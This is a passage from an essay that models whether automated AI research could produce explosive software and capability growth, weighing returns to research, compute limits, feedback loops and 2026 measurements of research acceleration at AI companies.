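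The missing progress seems to come from methods that help more as models grow. Gundlach and colleagues trained models of various sizes using the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, and the LSTM, the older design it replaced. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better level. The gap between the LSTM and an early Transformer grows to a factor of 352 when extrapolated to the amounts of compute used for training in 2023. A better rule for dividing compute between model size and training data adds another factor of 3.7. Measured on a logarithmic scale, these two changes make up 88% of the gain that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct.

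This biases r upward if the aim is to predict progress on fixed hardware. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate the problem with a series of ever larger Transformers that all use the same design. The series becomes 63% more efficient each year when measured against LSTMs, but stays twice as efficient when measured against ordinary Transformers. Because the design never changes, the apparent progress comes entirely from compute and would end when compute stopped growing.

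The size of the bias is unknown. A company with a fixed but very large stock of chips could still get the full benefit of another advance as large as the Transformer, if it found one. The experiments used models of at most 29 million parameters, so the 352-fold figure requires extrapolating far beyond them. Gundlach and colleagues also stop at 2023 and leave out later gains from training models to reason.

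### Whether AI could need fewer experiments

Eth and Davidson anticipated the argument from compute and gave several replies. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for an experiment of a given size. Researchers can also learn about large models from small ones, as when OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. Abundant AI labour could catch bugs before an experiment starts, choose more informative tests and end failing ones early. Research could also move towards prompting and scaffolding, which need little compute.

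The weakest of these replies is that experiments can use less compute. If useful experiments must stay near the frontier in scale, more efficient training reduces the compute needed for both the experiments and the frontier model, or allows both to grow, and a company can run no more experiments than before. Small experiments may also miss the methods that Gundlach and colleagues found most valuable, because these show little advantage at small scale.

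There is now direct evidence for the argument that AI could choose experiments better. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave AI models and 24 human experts eight open-ended AI research problems. Each participant designed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same coding agent did the programming for everyone. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on a single Nvidia H100, a standard AI chip. The strongest model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, used experimental compute 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempt on each problem (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). It also cost about a thirtieth as much per attempt as the experts.

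A single gain of this size wouldn't sustain an explosion. With a compute share of 0.67, it would raise research effort by a factor of about 1.75, but the growing difficulty of finding ideas would gradually offset that increase. To keep progress accelerating on fixed chips, AI would have to keep getting better at choosing experiments as software improved. Each time software efficiency doubled, experiments would have to become about 1.5 times as informative per unit of compute if r is 1.39, the publication-based estimate, or about 2.1 times if r is 0.96, the company-based estimate.

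Recent progress has been faster than either. Jaffe and Sherburn find that the best models' efficiency with experimental compute has doubled about every three months since December 2025, while Chan and colleagues estimate that training efficiency doubles every 4.5 months. The comparison is encouraging for those who expect an explosion. But the newer models may also have benefited from more training compute, which wouldn't keep growing if hardware were fixed. The final quality of the models' solutions has doubled every 14.6 months since 2023, with no similar acceleration.

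TasteVal also measures time saved on one chip, where each experiment can build on the last, and Jaffe and Sherburn chose problems for their quick feedback. Frontier research may depend on slow, very large experiments. Opus 5.5 has chosen small experiments better than experts do, but a method like the Transformer, whose advantage grows with scale, could look unremarkable in all of them.

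## Models with several feedback loops and measurements inside AI companies, 2026

The estimates from 2025 are about whether software progress can keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips. But AI can also help design better chips, and the income it earns can buy more of them. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines software, chips, general research and economic output in one model. Progress in each field makes research in the others more productive, and higher output funds more research. Weak returns in one field therefore needn't stop an acceleration if returns in the others are strong enough.

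### Software, chips and output together

The condition for explosive growth, as Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) state it in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, is

ρ(M) > 1

M is a table with a row and a column for each thing that accumulates, such as software efficiency or the stock of chips. Each entry gives the percentage by which the yearly gain in one of them rises when another rises by 1%. ρ(M) is the table's dominant eigenvalue, which measures the combined strength of all the loops.

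A simplified version is easier to check by hand. Let f be the share of the work in a field that AI does, and set λ to 1. If AI and human work combine in a product formula like the one for compute and labour above, growth accelerates when

f(software)/β(software) + f(chips)/β(chips) + f(general)/β(general) + f(output) > 1

The last term is the share of ordinary production that AI does. With β = 1 for software, fully automating software research contributes 1/1, which alone equals the threshold. With β = 0.2 for chips, the value from Bloom and colleagues, automating 20% of chip research contributes 0.2/0.2, which also equals the threshold. Automating half of software research and a tenth of chip research would together reach it too, although neither would be enough alone. General research can't add much, because with β = 3.1 even full automation contributes only 0.32. Without the software and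 chip terms, the formula reduces to r + α > 1, the earlier condition for an automated economy.

The result that automating a fifth of chip research could set off an explosion is hard to believe, and it comes largely from the product formula. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a World Commerce Review column on this kind of model, acknowledges that the formula leaves out the drag from slow tasks, although AI could offset that drag by taking over new tasks fast enough. It also says that an explosion may take many decades to show up in output when conditions are close to the threshold.

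### The time each cycle takes

The loops also run at very different speeds. Designing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing technology could take decades, improving the main training process takes months, and rewriting a model's scaffolding can take seconds. Ord calls the time for one trip around a loop its generation time. The usual equations don't include generation time, so in them every improvement speeds up research immediately.

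Modelling progress in discrete cycles instead of continuously makes a large difference to the most extreme predictions. Suppose each cycle takes six months and adds A² to A, starting from A = 1. A then rises to 2, 6, 42 and 1,806, and passes 3 million after two and a half years. This is far faster than exponential growth, but A is finite at every date. Under the equivalent continuous equation, dA/dt = A² with t measured in cycles, A reaches infinity after six months.

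A can reach infinity at a finite date only if the cycles shrink towards zero fast enough that their total length is finite. Eth and Davidson's training runs, each 10% shorter than the last, would meet this condition. Cycles of one year, half a year, a third of a year and so on would not, because their total length grows without limit and only finitely many fit before any given date. If the cycles shrink fast enough, A can blow up even when each cycle adds less than the one before, as long as A keeps growing without bound. On this account, a minimum time per cycle rules out a blow-up, but the growing difficulty of finding ideas does not by itself.

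Even without cycles, growth can outpace every exponential without reaching infinity in finite time, as in the equation dA/dt = A · log(A). Ord therefore warns against treating a rising growth rate as a sign of hyperbolic growth. Monthly growth of 10%, then 20%, then 30% is compatible with both hyperbolic growth and growth that always stays finite. An r above 1 measured over a few years is limited evidence for an explosion, because later growth depends on returns that nobody has observed yet.

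Ord guesses that automation would shorten the cycles until they reached a minimum length. Progress would speed up while the cycles were shortening, then continue at a much faster exponential rate, and finally flatten out. This is less dramatic than a singularity but not necessarily safer, since even a tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of progress into each year.

### How many researchers can work at once

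A related objection concerns λ. The idea production function allows for duplicated work but assumes that doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same factor however many there already are. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, finds this implausible. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because some experiments must follow others, as in the extreme case that Trammell and Korinek described.

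Trammell adds a ceiling on how much research effort a field can use at once. Better tools and better ways of coordinating AI agents raise the ceiling, but developing them also takes research. If the ceiling rises as fast as the AI workforce, the standard result holds. If it rises more slowly but still faster than ideas get harder to find, an explosion still happens, but later. If it rises only as fast as ideas get harder to find, growth stays exponential. With the publication-based r of 1.39, the ceiling would have to rise by more than a factor of 1.65 with each doubling of software efficiency for progress to keep accelerating.

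A historical estimate of r below 1 still means that software improvements alone won't cause an intelligence explosion, but an estimate above 1 is no longer enough to show that they will. We would also need to know how fast the ceiling rises, and there is almost no research on that. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem for a fixed period, to see when extra agents stop helping.

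Besides adding more researchers, automation can produce AI researchers that get better at choosing what to try. Eli Lifland, Brendan Halstead, Alex Kastner and Daniel Kokotajlo call this skill "research taste" in their forecasting model, the AI Futures Model. The earlier equation can be extended to include it. If each doubling of software efficiency also makes every AI researcher 2^q times as productive, progress accelerates when r · (1 + q) exceeds 1. With the chess value of r = 0.83, a productivity gain of about 15% per doubling would be enough. With fixed compute and the company-based value of 0.32, productivity would have to more than quadruple per doubling.

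### Was the loop strong enough by mid-2026?

Cunningham and colleagues try to measure the whole loop without first settling how people, AI and experiments combine. Their condition for self-sustaining acceleration multiplies three quantities:

return to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of efficiency on capability > 1

The first is r, measured with compute included in research effort. They set it to about 1, since software efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. The index has risen by around 6.5 points each time effective compute has grown by a factor of e (about 2.7), or about 4.5 points per doubling.

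When r is 1, research effort has to double with each doubling of efficiency just to keep the growth rate steady. For AI to supply that increase by itself, effort must double over 4.5 points of the index, so the threshold is a rise of about 15% per point. One point is the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic released in close succession.

Cunningham and colleagues gauge how near AI has come by comparing Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 and scores 16 points lower. At that time there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers faster at all. By April 2026, Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold uplift in a survey. A fourfold increase over 16 points is about 9% per point, well short of 15%.

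The 9% is probably too high for the period. According to Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, the survey result, taken literally, would mean that employees were as productive as if they did everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast, which it considers very unlikely. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports an even larger rise in output, eight times as many lines of code per engineer, but adds that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. With compute's share of research at 0.67, four times the labour raises research effort only about 1.6-fold, which is less than 3% per point.

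The threshold is uncertain too, since it depends on r.

| r | Source of the estimate | Rise in research effort needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 0.96 | growth of OpenAI's inputs | 16% |
| 1 | Cunningham and colleagues | 15% |
| 1.39 | publication counts | 11% |
| 2.1 | efficiency growing tenfold a year, inputs threefold | 7% |

The last row uses a newer estimate of total software progress that Cunningham and colleagues list but leave out of their calibration. With that estimate, the 9% figure would be above the threshold but the 3% figure would still be below it, so it seems fairly safe to conclude that the loop was too weak over this period as a whole.

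But averages over sixteen points can hide a change at the end, and Cunningham and colleagues think the effect of each point is increasing. Going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. In Anthropic's tests of research decisions, its models beat people 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for its 2025 models.

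Even with stronger feedback, progress could still speed up only briefly. Suppose training consists of two steps that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that step eventually needed no compute, total efficiency would at most double.

### The case for diminishing returns

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), the futurist Ramez Naam draws on the same model but is more sceptical, estimating that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. The figures above can produce a gap of this size, since 15% is about five times the 3% that remains after allowing for experiments. This part of the argument does concern returns to research, and it is a reasonable reading of the evidence up to mid-2026.

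Naam's argument that keeping up the pace takes exponentially more resources is weaker support. Each 4.5-point gain in the ECI does require a doubling of effective compute. But a curve of benchmark scores against compute or money measures how capability responds to inputs, the third quantity in the condition, and not how much research it takes to double software efficiency. The curve's shape also depends on the benchmark's scale. Cunningham and colleagues measure capability as the exponential of the ECI. On that scale, the same doubling multiplies capability about 90-fold, so the same data show steeply increasing returns. Ord makes a similar point about chess, where progress looks linear in Elo points and exponential in the odds of winning.

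Naam's other main claim, that there are no signs of acceleration, dates from September 2026. New evidence on it appeared six weeks later.

### Measured acceleration at Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic studying internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. Its staff concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the main measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the ECI, which has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

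Other ways of analysing the benchmarks give values from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR says this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier progress was understated or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks. The starting date also matters. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis of Anthropic's figures from April 2026, shows growth rising 1.86-fold if the break comes at Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.28-fold if it comes one model later.

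METR's staff guess that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, and according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), they are confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain it. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) reports that METR also saw no strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR's researchers found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

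A doubled pace of progress is more than a one-off boost would be likely to produce, though it doesn't show that the acceleration can sustain itself. Suppose r = 1, λ = 1 and software efficiency triples each year. If AI doubled research effort once and its help then stayed level, half of the extra speed would disappear in a little over four months as ideas got harder to find, and after a year progress would be only 20% faster than before. So if progress has stayed at twice its old pace, AI's contribution must have kept growing.

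The METR researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026), who did not work on the assessment, estimates the size of that contribution in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Capability depends on software and training compute, so if only software speeds up, it must improve 2 to 3 times as fast to double the overall rate of capability progress. If labour and experimental compute matter equally to software progress, labour must be 4 to 9 times as productive. Cotra raises this to roughly 10 times because the easier discoveries have been made. Anthropic's staff informally report an uplift of about 12 times.

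Cotra's allowance for harder ideas looks small if r is 1. Keeping software progress at double speed for a full year would then take 6 times the research effort of the old trend by the end, a factor of 2 for the pace and 3 for the extra difficulty. If labour and compute are equally important, that means 36 times the labour. With an r of 2, it would take 12 times the labour, which matches the uplift that the staff report. Either the difficulty of finding new ideas in AI is rising more slowly than Cunningham and colleagues assume, or the part of the acceleration due to AI is smaller or more recent than the headline figure suggests. METR's staff think that other factors probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025, which is consistent with the second explanation.

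The self-reports also don't show each point of capability adding more than before. Reported uplift rose from fourfold in April to twelvefold in early November, while the index rose at about 29 points a year. Uplift therefore grew by roughly 7% per point, slightly below the earlier 9%, though informal surveys are too imprecise to show a decline. On these figures, research sped up mainly because the models improved faster, with each point of improvement helping about as much as before.
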